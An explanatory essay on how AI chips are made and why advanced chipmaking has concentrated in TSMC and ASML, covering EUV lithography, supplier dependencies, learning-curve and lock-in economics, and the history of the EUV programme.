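# The concentration of advanced chipmaking and the course of AI

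## How AI chips are made, and by whom

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, runs on specialised processors in large data centres, which can each hold hundreds of thousands of them. Companies such as Nvidia and Google design these processors but do not manufacture them. Almost all leading AI chips are made by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. A war, a blockade or a large earthquake in Taiwan could therefore stop most of the world's supply of new AI chips at once. TSMC prints the finest layers of its chips with a machine that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. ASML was close to collapse as late as 1988, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026), so the industry might have developed differently.

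How much this matters depends on what AI goes on to do. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A model that outdoes every mathematician but leaves growth, work and government roughly as they were is frontier AI, but not yet transformative AI. Companies need compute (computing power) to train and run frontier models, so the supply of chips affects when transformative AI arrives and in which country.

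An outcome is contingent if small, plausible changes in earlier events would have altered it. Whether chipmaking had to develop a bottleneck, which firm became that bottleneck, and where it is located are separate questions, and some of the answers may be more contingent than others. The cost of a modern chip factory might push any version of the industry towards one or two manufacturers, even if a handful of decisions determined which firms they were. The choice of firm also doesn't fix the location, since TSMC can build factories in Arizona.

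### From design to data centre

Nvidia's B200, a processor from the company's Blackwell generation, goes through all the usual stages of chipmaking, starting with design. Nvidia's engineers describe what the circuits should do, and software from Synopsys or Cadence (both American) or Siemens EDA (German-owned) turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Few companies design AI chips at this level. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's supply of two key components of AI chips in 2025.

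The layout has to suit a particular process node, which is a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres, such as 5 nm or 3 nm, though the names no longer match the size of any feature on the chip. Nvidia chose TSMC's 4NP process, a relative of the 5 nm node, although a newer node was available. TSMC has produced 3 nm chips in volume since 2022 and 2 nm chips since 2025. Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 use 3 nm.

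The next step is making the masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip at several times its final size. TSMC has its own mask technology but depends on others for materials and tools. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) lists two suppliers of the blank plates for the finest layers, AGC and Hoya, both Japanese. The machines that draw patterns on the blanks come from IMS Nanofabrication in Austria and from NuFlare and JEOL in Japan. Lasertec (Japan) and KLA (United States) make the equipment that checks for flaws.

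TSMC then takes a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, and builds the chips on it layer by layer. For each layer, it deposits a film of material, coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and projects the mask's pattern onto the coating, a step called lithography. It bakes and develops the wafer to fix the pattern, then uses reactive gases to etch away the material that the coating leaves bare. Sometimes the factory also fires ions into the silicon to tune its electrical properties. It then strips off the coating and starts on the next layer. According to the *Strategic report* in ASML's annual report for 2025, turning a bare wafer into finished chips can take up to six months.

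Most of these steps have several possible suppliers. Lam Research and Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are the main makers of etching machines. The light-sensitive chemicals come largely from Japanese companies such as JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo. Lithography is much more concentrated. Nikon and Canon in Japan still sell machines that use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), with wavelengths of 193 nm or longer, but ASML leads that market too, and it has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which uses light of 13.5 nm. A modern chip needs both kinds of machine, DUV for most of the layers and EUV for the few with the smallest and densest features. Only Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States come near TSMC in running the whole sequence at the newest nodes.

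When the wafer is finished, a testing machine touches each chip with fine probes to check whether it works. The share of chips that work is called the yield. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States make most of these machines.

A working processor is still of little use to an AI company, because it computes faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. The B200 therefore combines two large processor dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American. TSMC joins the dies and memory stacks using a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places them side by side on a layer of very fine wiring. That layer sits on a base that connects to the circuit board. Specialists such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States also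 do this kind of assembly, called advanced packaging, but TSMC does most of it for AI chips. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, but Epoch AI, drawing on trade sources, uses a range of 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025.

The four American designers took nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Packaging and memory therefore limited production that year, rather than the processors themselves. A processor die leaves the fab (the chip factory) about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and is packaged about eight weeks before shipping.

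The last step is the least concentrated. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, Taiwanese companies with plants in several countries, mount the chips on boards, add cooling and networking, and assemble the racks that go to data centres.

### How an EUV machine prints a pattern

Light spreads when it meets a fine pattern, and the finer the pattern, the wider the spread. If a set of lines repeats every *p* nanometres, light of wavelength λ leaves it at an angle whose sine is λ/*p*. The optics have to catch this spreading light in order to rebuild the image on the wafer, and any light that misses them takes detail with it. A shorter wavelength spreads less from the same lines, so the optics catch more of it. The Rayleigh criterion puts this in one formula:

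smallest printable feature = k₁ × λ / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else engineers can tune, and it cannot go below 0.25 for repeating lines printed in a single exposure.

The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and reach an NA of 1.35 with a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print lines as narrow as about 36 nm. A standard EUV machine, with 13.5 nm light and an NA of 0.33, can print lines of about 10 nm, and the newer "High-NA" model, with an NA of 0.55, about 6 nm. The standard EUV machine's wavelength is 14 times shorter than DUV's, but its resolution is only three or four times finer because its optics collect a narrower cone of light. Node names such as "3 nm" mean little, since no machine on sale could print a line that narrow in one exposure.

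Chipmakers can get below the 36 nm limit with DUV by printing one layer in several exposures, called multi-patterning. Each extra exposure requires another mask and more processing, and adds another chance of error. Works in Progress estimates that one EUV exposure can replace three or four rounds of DUV on a 7 nm chip.

The hard part is producing the light and keeping it from being absorbed. A generator releases 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, each about 30 micrometres across. A laser hits each droplet twice as it falls. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second, stronger one turns it into a plasma so hot that it emits light at 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so the whole process runs in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. One set of mirrors gathers the light and directs it at the mask, which is a mirror with the circuit pattern on it. A second set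 collects the reflected pattern, shrinks it to a quarter of its size and focuses it on the wafer.

According to *ASML* (Frontier | Winston, 2026), the light is reflected about eleven times along its path, and each mirror returns at most 70% of what reaches it, so only about 2% arrives. A single reflecting layer would return around 1%, so each mirror has up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, whose faint reflections add up. Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors, says that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre high.

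Because so little light reaches the wafer, the machine's speed depends heavily on the brightness of its light source. ASML rates its current standard model at 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than the previous model. In April 2025, it demonstrated a 1,000-watt source that should allow even higher speeds.

### What the market shares count

Two figures for TSMC's dominance circulate widely, "about 70%" and "over 90%", and they measure different things. The lower one is TSMC's share of foundry revenue, which reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from the Taipei firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9%, followed by China's SMIC with 5.4%, Taiwan's UMC with 3.9% and the American company GlobalFoundries with 3.2%. These shares cover chips from every node, old and new, from simple washing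 machine controllers to AI processors, but exclude the chips that companies such as Intel make for themselves. Because advanced wafers cost far more than old ones, TSMC's share of revenue is larger than its share of wafers.

The higher figure covers only advanced chips. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of production at the 3 to 5 nm nodes at approximately 90%. Epoch uses that number as an input to scale TSMC's sales up to a world total of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers for products shipped in 2025, so it is best read as a round figure. Most of those wafers go into phones, laptops and other products. TSMC's share of the leading AI chips is higher still, since it makes all the Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon processors that Epoch counts. News stories add confusion when they quote "over 90%" as Taiwan's share, because moving TSMC production to Arizona lowers Taiwan's share but not TSMC's.

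ASML's share of EUV machines is 100%, and the number of machines is small. *Financial performance*, in ASML's 2025 report, records sales of 48 EUV systems that year, of which 44 were standard machines and four were High-NA, compared with 44 in total in 2024. ASML also sold 279 DUV systems in 2025. In July 2026 ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 standard EUV machines. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would make roughly 85 machines and then 110. By October the company had concluded that even this would not fully meet demand, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*. The step from 48 to 65 is not a growth rate, because the first figure is sales and the second is capacity. Machine counts also leave out the gains from faster models and from upgrades to machines already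 in the field.

### The suppliers behind ASML

ASML mainly designs and assembles its machines, and about 80% of its bill of materials comes from outside. By its own breakdown, some 900 of its roughly 5,000 suppliers provide parts and modules for its products, and about 4,200 provide everything else a large company buys. A few of the 900 make components that ASML can get nowhere else, and the company lists this dependence among its main risks. It does not publish a full list of these suppliers, so the table draws on VerWey's list of suppliers.

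| Part of the EUV machine | Supplier | Country | Tie to ASML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors | Carl Zeiss SMT | Germany | ASML owns 24.9% |
| High-power laser that hits the tin | Trumpf | Germany | Independent |
| Light source, including the droplet generator | Cymer | United States | ASML owns it |
| Vessel that houses the light source | VDL Enabling Technologies | Netherlands | Independent |
| Wafer-handling parts | VDL Enabling Technologies; Berliner Glas | Netherlands; Germany | Independent; ASML owns it |

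Only Zeiss supplies the projection mirrors, and only Trumpf supplies the high-power lasers. According to Works in Progress, Trumpf's vice chairman has described his firm and ASML as a "virtually merged company".

A sole supplier is a single point of failure only if customers cannot replace it soon enough. In AI, a gap of a year or two matters a great deal because the leading models change within months. Another precision engineering firm could probably learn to build a steel vessel in a tolerable time, but Zeiss's mirrors would be harder to replace. Even Zeiss, which already knows how to make them, needs months for a standard mirror and about a year for a High-NA one, according to Frontier | Winston.

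TSMC and ASML are both single points of failure, but losing TSMC would reduce the supply of AI chips sooner. If TSMC's fabs stopped, shipments of new AI chips would run down within about four months, the time it takes to turn a processor die into a finished product, and sooner if the packaging lines stopped as well. If ASML stopped delivering machines, the fabs would keep making chips with the ones they have. About 95% of the lithography machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Chip output would stop growing long before it fell, provided that ASML's roughly 10,000 support staff could still service the machines.

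Some dependencies are on a single country rather than a single firm. Two of the three makers of HBM are South Korean. The two firms that VerWey lists for EUV mask blanks, Hoya and AGC, are both Japanese. AGC could perhaps stand in for Hoya after a factory fire, but a Japanese export ban would stop exports from both.

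## Why advanced chipmaking narrows to a few firms

The industry that now depends on TSMC had far more manufacturers 25 years ago. WikiChip's *Technology Node*, a reference page on chipmaking, lists the firms with a fab for logic chips (such as processors) at each process node. About 27 firms reached the 130 nm node, which arrived in 2001, but only three reached 10 nm.

| Process node | First year | Firms (approximate) |
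|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 | 27 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 19 |
| 65 nm | 2005 | 14 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 14 |
| 32/28 nm | 2009–10 | 10 |
| 22/20 nm | 2012 | 6 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 6 |
| 10 nm | 2016 | 3 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 3 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 3 |

These lists include firms that reached a node years after the leaders, so fewer firms were competing at the leading edge at any one time. Below 10 nm, the lists also seem to include planned factories as well as working ones. WikiChip lists GlobalFoundries at 7 nm, for example, but the computing magazine Communications of the ACM reported that the company halted its 7 nm work in August 2018. The last two rows therefore use other sources. The Hoover Institution (2023) found that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make logic chips below 10 nm at commercial scale, which excludes China's SMIC, which WikiChip also lists at 7 nm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge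 foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*, the same three firms had all started 2 nm-class production by December 2025, although Samsung's version is arguably a renamed 3 nm process.

A chipmaker can leave the leading edge and stay in business. UMC and GlobalFoundries chose not to compete there and still sell chips made on older nodes.

### The cost of staying in

An advanced fab now costs $10–20 billion, and a single High-NA EUV machine costs more than $400 million, according to ICLE, an American think tank on law and economics. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) notes that a fab can take several years to build. A manufacturer has to commit the money long before it knows whether its process will work or whether it will have customers.

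Engineers have to develop the manufacturing process before the fab can produce anything, and this costs roughly the same whether the firm sells a hundred thousand wafers or several million. Suppose a node costs $10 billion to develop (an illustrative figure, not an estimate) and the market will buy ten million wafers of it, about three years of sales of all 3 to 5 nm chips at the 2025 rate. A single firm supplying the whole market has to recover $1,000 on each wafer. If ten firms each develop their own process and split the market equally, each has to recover $10,000 a wafer. When development costs rise faster than sales from one node to the next, fewer firms can cover them.

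The same calculation shows why cost alone need not lead to a monopoly. The burden is $2,000 a wafer with two firms and $3,000 with three. Customers might well pay the extra to avoid depending on one supplier.

Chip designers can't easily switch between suppliers. A chip's layout is tied to one node, and engineers draw and check it with a process design kit from the fab, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. A company that wants to move a design from TSMC to Samsung has to rework the layout with a different kit, test it again and pay for new masks. It also can't rely on node names to find an equivalent process, since WikiChip rates Intel's 10 nm as comparable to other firms' 7 nm.

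This protects a foundry's current orders better than its future ones. Each new node comes with a new design kit, so a company planning its next chip has to redo much of the work even if it stays with the same foundry. A rival with a better process probably gets an opening every two or three years, but only if that process is ready on time. Chip buyers expect steady gains on a schedule, and ICLE warns that a manufacturer one node behind can lose customers for years.

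### Learning from volume

Early in a chip's production, as much as 90% of output can be faulty, and with experience the share can fall below 10% (Irwin and Klenow, 1994). *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, the paper that reports these figures, provided the first systematic evidence on how much chipmakers learn from one another's production.

Irwin and Klenow studied quarterly shipments of DRAM, the working memory of computers, by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992. Their data covered seven generations of chip, from 4K (about four thousand bits of storage) to 16M (about 16 million). They left out companies such as IBM that made memory only for their own machines.

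They had no data on the firms' costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. In their model, each firm chooses how much to produce given what its rivals produce, and a firm with a larger share earns a larger margin:

cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8)

The 1.8 is the assumed sensitivity of demand, meaning that a 1% price cut raises sales by 1.8%. A firm with 18% of the market would have a cost equal to 90% of the price. "Cost" here means the cost of making one more chip, minus the future savings from the experience of making it.

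The next step was to see how this cost fell as output piled up. On average it dropped by about 20% each time a firm's experience doubled. Experience included other firms' output, but at a discount, because a firm learned about three times as much from a chip of its own as from a rival's. In round numbers:

experience = own past output + 0.3 × rivals' past output

The discount on competitors' experience strongly affects how far an industry concentrates. Suppose one firm has made half of all chips so far and another has made a tenth, and each chip a competitor makes counts for 0.3 of a firm's own. Out of every 100 chips, the large firm has the experience of 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 65, and the small one has 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37. At a 20% learning rate, the large firm's costs are about 17% lower. If firms learned nothing from each other, the ratio would be five to one and the large firm's costs would be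 40% lower. Knowledge that spreads between competitors when engineers change jobs or talk to each other therefore removes more than half of the leader's advantage. A 17% cost advantage is still large in a business that sells a standard product at a standard price.

The 20% estimate may be somewhat high. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall with time as well as with output, the average fell only to 18%, but the estimate for the 1M chip fell almost to zero. A later study of the same industry, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, accounted for firms selling several products at once and found smaller effects, with the most learning at the start of a product's life.

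Little of what firms learned in making one generation of chips carried over to the next, which is a more serious problem for the idea that learning creates lasting dominance. Experience with the previous chip made a real difference to costs in only two of the seven cases. Seven new firms entered the market at the 64K generation while five left, and at 256K four entered and three left. If modern logic worked the same way, the leader's advantage in production experience would largely disappear at each new node. But the data cover only memory and end in 1992, so modern logic may be different. If a manufacturer that is late with one node really does lose customers for years, lost experience is probably not the whole reason. Lost profits, which would have paid for the next fab, and lost trust could matter as much.

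### How chance can pick the winner

In a market where being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead, one competitor is likely to end up dominant, but it is hard to predict which. The economist Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) presents the best-known model of such a market. The working-paper version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), describes the same mechanism.

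Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each buys once, choosing whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. A technology's value has a fixed part, which differs between the two kinds of buyer, and a part that grows with the number of people who have already chosen it.

Suppose A and B are foundries. Each kind of customer prefers its favourite by 2 units of value, and every past sale adds 0.2 to a foundry's appeal because its yields improve. A customer who likes B will still choose A if

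0.2 × (A's sales − B's sales) > 2

which happens once A leads by more than 10 sales. From then on both kinds of customer choose A, every sale widens the gap, and B never sells again. This is lock-in. The same thing happens in reverse if B gets more than 10 ahead.

Until one foundry has a decisive lead, each customer buys from the one they prefer, so each sale is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Each foundry starts with a 50% chance of taking the whole market, and it takes 121 sales on average to decide the winner. Small early accidents change the odds considerably. If the first five customers all happen to prefer A, which has a probability of one in 32, A's chance of taking the whole market rises to 73%.

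Higher quality still makes a foundry more likely to win, but doesn't guarantee it. If the customers who like A prefer it by 4 units instead of 2, they will stick with it until B leads by more than 20, and A wins about 66% of the time.

The result is also hard to undo. By the time A leads by 50 sales, even the customers who first preferred B value A by 8 units more. A government that wanted to revive B would have to pay more than 8 units to win the next sale. A small subsidy early on, when the lead was near 10, could have changed the outcome.

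A market doesn't narrow this way if a product becomes less attractive as more people buy it. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so it shares the market with other sources. Similarly, when a foundry's order books are full, customers who can't get wafers have a reason to go elsewhere. Two suppliers can also coexist if the gains from experience level off before either has a large enough lead.

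The model also fits foundries imperfectly because Arthur assumed that nobody owned the technologies or set their prices. Foundries do set prices, and one that is falling behind can sell at a loss to catch up.

### The dispute over lock-in

Ownership is central to the objection that two other economists, Liebowitz and Margolis, raise in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They accept that early events can have lasting effects, but they think most cases are harmless. If two options are equally good, it makes no difference to the economy which one wins. If the loser later turns out to have been better, but nobody could have known at the time, the outcome is regrettable but not a mistake. Lock-in is a market failure only if people didn't get a better option that was known and attainable. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that this should be rare, because somebody could make money by preventing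 it.

Liebowitz and Margolis used one of Arthur's own examples to make the point. The first user of technology A gets a benefit of 10 and the first user of B gets only 4, but B improves faster and overtakes A after about thirty users. In Arthur's account, everyone picks A, so B never gets enough users to overtake it. Liebowitz and Margolis gave each technology an owner who can pay early users to join and earn the money back from later ones. If the owners expect 100 users, A's owner can profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting them and B's owner up to 2,090, so B's owner can outbid A's and the better technology wins.

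Their real-world example is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before the rival VHS format arrived in 1977. VHS tapes could record for longer, which buyers wanted, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009) reports a supporting laboratory study in which people chose between competing platforms. In 60 runs, they never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a large head start.

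The economic historian Paul David had made the opposite case famous with the QWERTY keyboard, which he presented in 1985 as an inferior layout that survived because everyone had already learned it. The example is still contested. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) argues that the layout came from deliberate design and business strategy.

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that his critics had changed the subject. Lock-in, as he and Arthur used the term, means that a system has settled into a state, good or bad, that it can't leave without an outside shock. He added that it matters who wins a market even if nothing is wasted, since owners and employees care and the structure of an industry can affect later innovation. He also thought his critics set the bar too high by counting only errors that are still worth fixing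 at the full cost of repair, since some of that cost might have been avoidable. Earlier, in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) called part of their argument circular because it assumes that markets will correct any failure that is profitable to correct.

Arthur argues in *Increasing Returns* that the winner "need not be the best" and may owe its dominance partly to chance. This doesn't rule out cases where the winner is the best.

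Much of this dispute is about waste, but an outcome can depend on chance without being wasteful. TSMC could be the best foundry possible and still owe its position to luck, if another company with the same orders would have become just as good. Liebowitz and Margolis would call that harmless, but they wouldn't deny that it can happen.

Their evidence does limit how much luck can explain. If buyers reliably find the better product, small accidents can decide the result only when the contenders are close in quality. Betamax had a two-year lead but still lost to a rival with longer tapes, an advantage anyone could check. Chipmaking seems more open to accident than video recorders were, because a foundry's quality depends partly on how much it has already sold. Nobody could have ranked the foundries of 2025 by looking at their factories in 1990, since their later orders helped determine how good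 they became.

David proposed two conditions for a genuine turning point. First, the industry must have had several workable paths, each stable enough that it would not soon have reached the same outcome anyway. Second, whatever selected one path must have been unintended, or done for reasons unrelated to the consequences that interest us now. The second condition is easy to meet for AI, since hardly anyone placing chip orders in the 1990s was thinking about it. The first requires evidence about particular rivals and what they could have done.

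### What memory chips suggest

Even if the industry's history had gone differently, the costs and the learning would probably have left only a few firms at today's leading edge, though the number could have been two or five. Siebert and Zulehner, who studied the memory industry, describe research showing that many industries grow to hundreds of firms and then shrink abruptly to a handful. It looks much less certain which firms would have survived and where they would have been. Irwin and Klenow found that chipmakers learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, which removes one reason for production to gather in a single country. They also quote IBM engineers who said in 1982 that their plants in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Burlington, Vermont, regularly shared lessons about yield. Other observers thought such knowledge was hard to move between plants, and Irwin and Klenow had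 no plant-level data to settle the question.

Memory doesn't fit well with any winner-take-all theory, since Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron still share the market for HBM. One plausible reason is that ordinary memory is a standard product. Irwin and Klenow could treat DRAM from different makers as the same good at the same price, whereas a processor has to be redesigned for each foundry. High fixed costs reduced the number of memory makers, but buyers could switch between those that remained. This explanation fits the outcome, but it is easy to find an explanation after the fact.

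The history of memory chips better supports the idea that the winners were not settled in advance. Four firms sold chips in all seven generations that Irwin and Klenow studied: Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC of Japan, and Texas Instruments of the United States. None of them makes high-bandwidth memory today. Of the firms that do, Samsung had sold in only five generations, and Micron and Hyundai, whose memory business became SK Hynix, in four. Siebert and Zulehner write in their summary that early entrants survive more often, but here the most experienced firms as of 1992, mostly Japanese, lost out to two South Korean firms and one American firm.

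This doesn't prove that small events decided the outcome, because South Korean firms may have had deeper advantages. Politics clearly had some effect. After a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, the Japanese government pressed its chipmakers to cut output. Irwin and Klenow estimated that for two generations of chips, this had about the same effect as raising Japanese producers' costs by 25%. The agreement could easily have had different terms, but its effect on those two generations doesn't show that it caused Japan's later decline.

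TSMC does not have a monopoly on advanced logic chips, since Samsung and Intel are still at the leading edge. Both also make chips for themselves, which gives them some production volume even when outside customers choose TSMC. Pure-play foundries, which make only other companies' designs, have no in-house demand to rely on. After GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading-edge processes in 2018, TSMC was the only pure-play foundry still doing so.

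## How ASML became the only maker of EUV machines

The market for lithography machines has become even more concentrated than chipmaking. In 1996 Nikon held 45–50% of it, Canon about 25%, ASML about 20% and the American firm Silicon Valley Group (SVG) under 5%, according to Borrus's draft paper *Foreign Participation in US-Funded R&D* (1998). Fifteen years later, only ASML was still trying to build an EUV machine. Several decisions in between could have gone differently, though the outcome became harder to change over time.

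### An idea that few people wanted

In the mid-1980s Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, wanted to print chips using light with a much shorter wavelength than the industry then used. He knew of no lens or mirror that could focus it well enough until he read about a new kind of mirror built from many thin layers. He used this kind of mirror to focus an image and presented the result to the Japan Society of Applied Physics in 1986. He later recalled that the audience was "highly skeptical", according to *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile by the international optics society SPIE. NTT preferred other methods but let him continue.

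The idea probably didn't depend on him. In the same year, researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs asked the US government to fund a similar system. The reviewers replied that nobody would ever need to print features of 0.1 micrometres on silicon chips, as VerWey recounts. (A standard EUV machine now prints lines a tenth as wide.) Andrew Hawryluk of Lawrence Livermore, a US government laboratory, also met a hostile audience when he presented his team's plans, and he went home vowing never to speak about the subject again. A week later Bill Brinkman of Bell Labs phoned him and then secured money from the US Department of Energy, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own history of the project.

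ASML was not yet involved, and in 1988 it almost closed. The Dutch electronics company Philips had set it up in 1984 as a joint venture with the equipment maker ASM International. ASML's first machine moved the wafer table with oil pressure, tended to leak, and sold badly. ASM International pulled out, and Philips considered shutting ASML down. According to Works in Progress, board member Gerd Lorenz persuaded Philips to give ASML more time because he worried about Europe's dependence on Asia for strategic technology.

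Closing ASML would have been an ordinary business decision, since it was losing to better machines and had no obvious way to catch up. If Philips had closed it, Nikon and Canon would have entered the 1990s with only much smaller competitors. The decision to keep it open seems to have rested more heavily on one person, Lorenz, than any other decision in this history. That decision gave ASML time, but the company recovered because its next machine, the PAS 5500 of 1991, consisted of separate modules that technicians could quickly replace in the factory. Nikon's machine was more precise, but IBM chose ASML's partly because it would spend less time out of service.

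### Why the rival methods lost

For many years, specialists expected X-rays to replace ordinary light in chipmaking. IBM alone spent an estimated $1 billion or more on X-ray lithography, according to *How ASML Got EUV* (Potter, 2025). Other companies backed beams of electrons or ions (charged atoms), which can also print finer detail than light.

A chip factory makes money only if each machine can print fine detail and expose many wafers an hour, a rate known as throughput. The rival methods all had trouble with speed, cost or reliability, and throughput was the main obstacle for those that used particle beams.

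| Method | How it prints | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray proximity | X-rays pass through a mask held a few micrometres from the wafer | Needed a particle accelerator; the mask had to be as fine as the chip |
| Electron beam, direct writing | A beam draws the pattern without a mask | Took many tens of hours per wafer |
| Electron projection | Electrons carry the pattern of a mask to the wafer | Electrons heated and distorted the mask; low throughput |
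| Ion projection | Ions carry the pattern of a mask to the wafer | Large, expensive ion sources; low throughput |

A rough calculation shows how hard it was for a slow machine to compete on cost per exposure. Suppose a machine costs $120 million, the price of ASML's first pre-production EUV system in 2010, and runs 80% of the time for five years. At 125 wafers an hour, it makes about 4.4 million exposures, or about $27 of purchase price per exposure. An electron-beam machine that takes 30 hours per wafer would make about 1,200 exposures in that time, so it would have to cost about $32,000 to match that figure.

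Electron beams also became less competitive as chips improved. According to the industry site SemiWiki, a smaller beam can draw finer lines but takes longer to cover a wafer. Electron beams remain useful for making masks and prototypes, where speed matters less.

X-ray lithography had no optics to shrink the image, so engineers had to make masks with features as small as those on the chip. They also needed a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, to produce the X-rays, and IBM commissioned one for about $25 million. The case for this spending rested on the belief that ordinary light could not print features much below 250 nm. Better lenses, masks and chemicals allowed it to print features well below that size. Engineers had been predicting the end of optical lithography since the 1970s, and joked that it was always six or seven years away.

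### Intel keeps the American programme alive

By the mid-1990s the Department of Energy was funding EUV research at the Livermore, Sandia and Berkeley national laboratories. Budget cuts in 1996 threatened to end the work, and Intel had to decide whether to pay for it instead.

EUV looked risky. In 1997 a task force convened by Sematech, the American chip industry's research consortium, ranked it fourth among the likely successors to existing lithography, behind X-ray, electron projection and ion projection. But Intel's research director, John Carruthers, had concluded that the company had no other way to keep shrinking its chips. When he proposed a billion-dollar bet on EUV, Andy Grove, who ran Intel, pounded the table in anger. Gordon Moore, the company's co-founder, also saw no alternative, and Grove went along with the plan, according to SPIE.

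Intel provided temporary funding to keep the researchers together, then formed a consortium, EUV LLC, with the chipmakers Motorola and AMD. The consortium signed an agreement with the laboratories in March 1997, according to *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998), a report for Congress. The public announcement followed in September, which is why some histories give the later date. In return for its money, EUV LLC gained access to more than 100 researchers and the rights to the technology they developed.

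The reported sums also vary. The Commerce Department and VerWey give $250 million, Borrus gives about $225 million from the private members, and Works in Progress gives more than $270 million over six years. The $250 million and $225 million figures come from the plans, so the $270 million figure may reflect what the consortium later spent.

Without Intel, the American teams would probably have broken up, but EUV research would have continued elsewhere. ASML hired Jos Benschop in 1997 to start its own programme. A year later it formed a European consortium, EUCLIDES, with the mirror maker Zeiss and the British firm Oxford Instruments. By 1999 the consortium had preliminary estimates of throughput and cost (Kaiser and Ockwell, 1999, *EUCLIDES*). Japan also had a publicly funded programme. Intel's decision probably had more effect on the speed of the work and on which companies benefited than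 on whether anyone pursued EUV.

### Which toolmakers could join

EUV LLC's founders were chipmakers, so they needed another company to turn the research into a machine they could buy. SVG took part from the beginning and was strong in the most advanced machines, but it had a tiny share of the market. The chipmakers also refused to rely on one supplier, even an American one.

Nikon and Canon were the obvious candidates, since they sold most of the world's lithography machines. But the United States had worried for years about Japanese competition in chips. When the government announced the agreement, the first question from reporters was how it would avoid strengthening Japan's toolmakers. A month later, four House Democrats sent the energy secretary 23 questions about the arrangement, according to AIP's *Congressional Challenge to DOE/Intel CRADA; DOE Hearing* (1997). The agreement required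 participants to use the results to support American manufacturing, and the government effectively barred Nikon and Canon from taking part.

Admitting ASML to the consortium was a compromise. Intel wanted the company included to speed up the research, while some officials objected that a foreign company would profit from technology that taxpayers had helped to fund. Borrus, writing during the dispute, favoured admitting ASML because the Netherlands had an open economy and a stronger ASML would reduce dependence on Nikon and Canon. He expected its admission to make the lithography market less concentrated.

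The government approved ASML's participation in February 1999. Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) reported in June that the company had signed its contract. Accounts of the terms differ. According to VerWey, ASML promised an American factory comparable in size to its Dutch one and agreed to buy 55% of the components for its future EUV machines from American suppliers. Works in Progress says that ASML promised a research centre instead of a factory, that the 55% applied only to machines sold in the United States, and that nobody enforced the commitment.

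Microprocessor Report's *Extreme Lithography* (2000) estimated that membership gave companies an advantage of up to two years over the rest of the industry, but it did not guarantee success. ASML was still pursuing an alternative to EUV, electron projection, through a joint venture with Applied Materials, as ASML's *Joint development agreement announced to advance SCALPEL lithography* records. It closed the venture in early 2001 because electron projection had lower throughput and less room for improvement than EUV. Canon had announced a few weeks earlier that it would end its X-ray research, while Nikon continued with both electron projection and EUV.

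Later in 2001 ASML bought SVG, which was short of cash. Intel had decided SVG could not deliver an EUV machine and lobbied for the sale. Washington, which could have blocked the sale, spent months on a national security review. Its main concern was Tinsley, an SVG subsidiary that polished precision optics. VerWey writes that ASML had to divest Tinsley, but according to ASML's *ASM Lithography and Silicon Valley Group receive CFIUS approval* (2001), it only had to try in good faith to sell the subsidiary, or else run it under restrictions.

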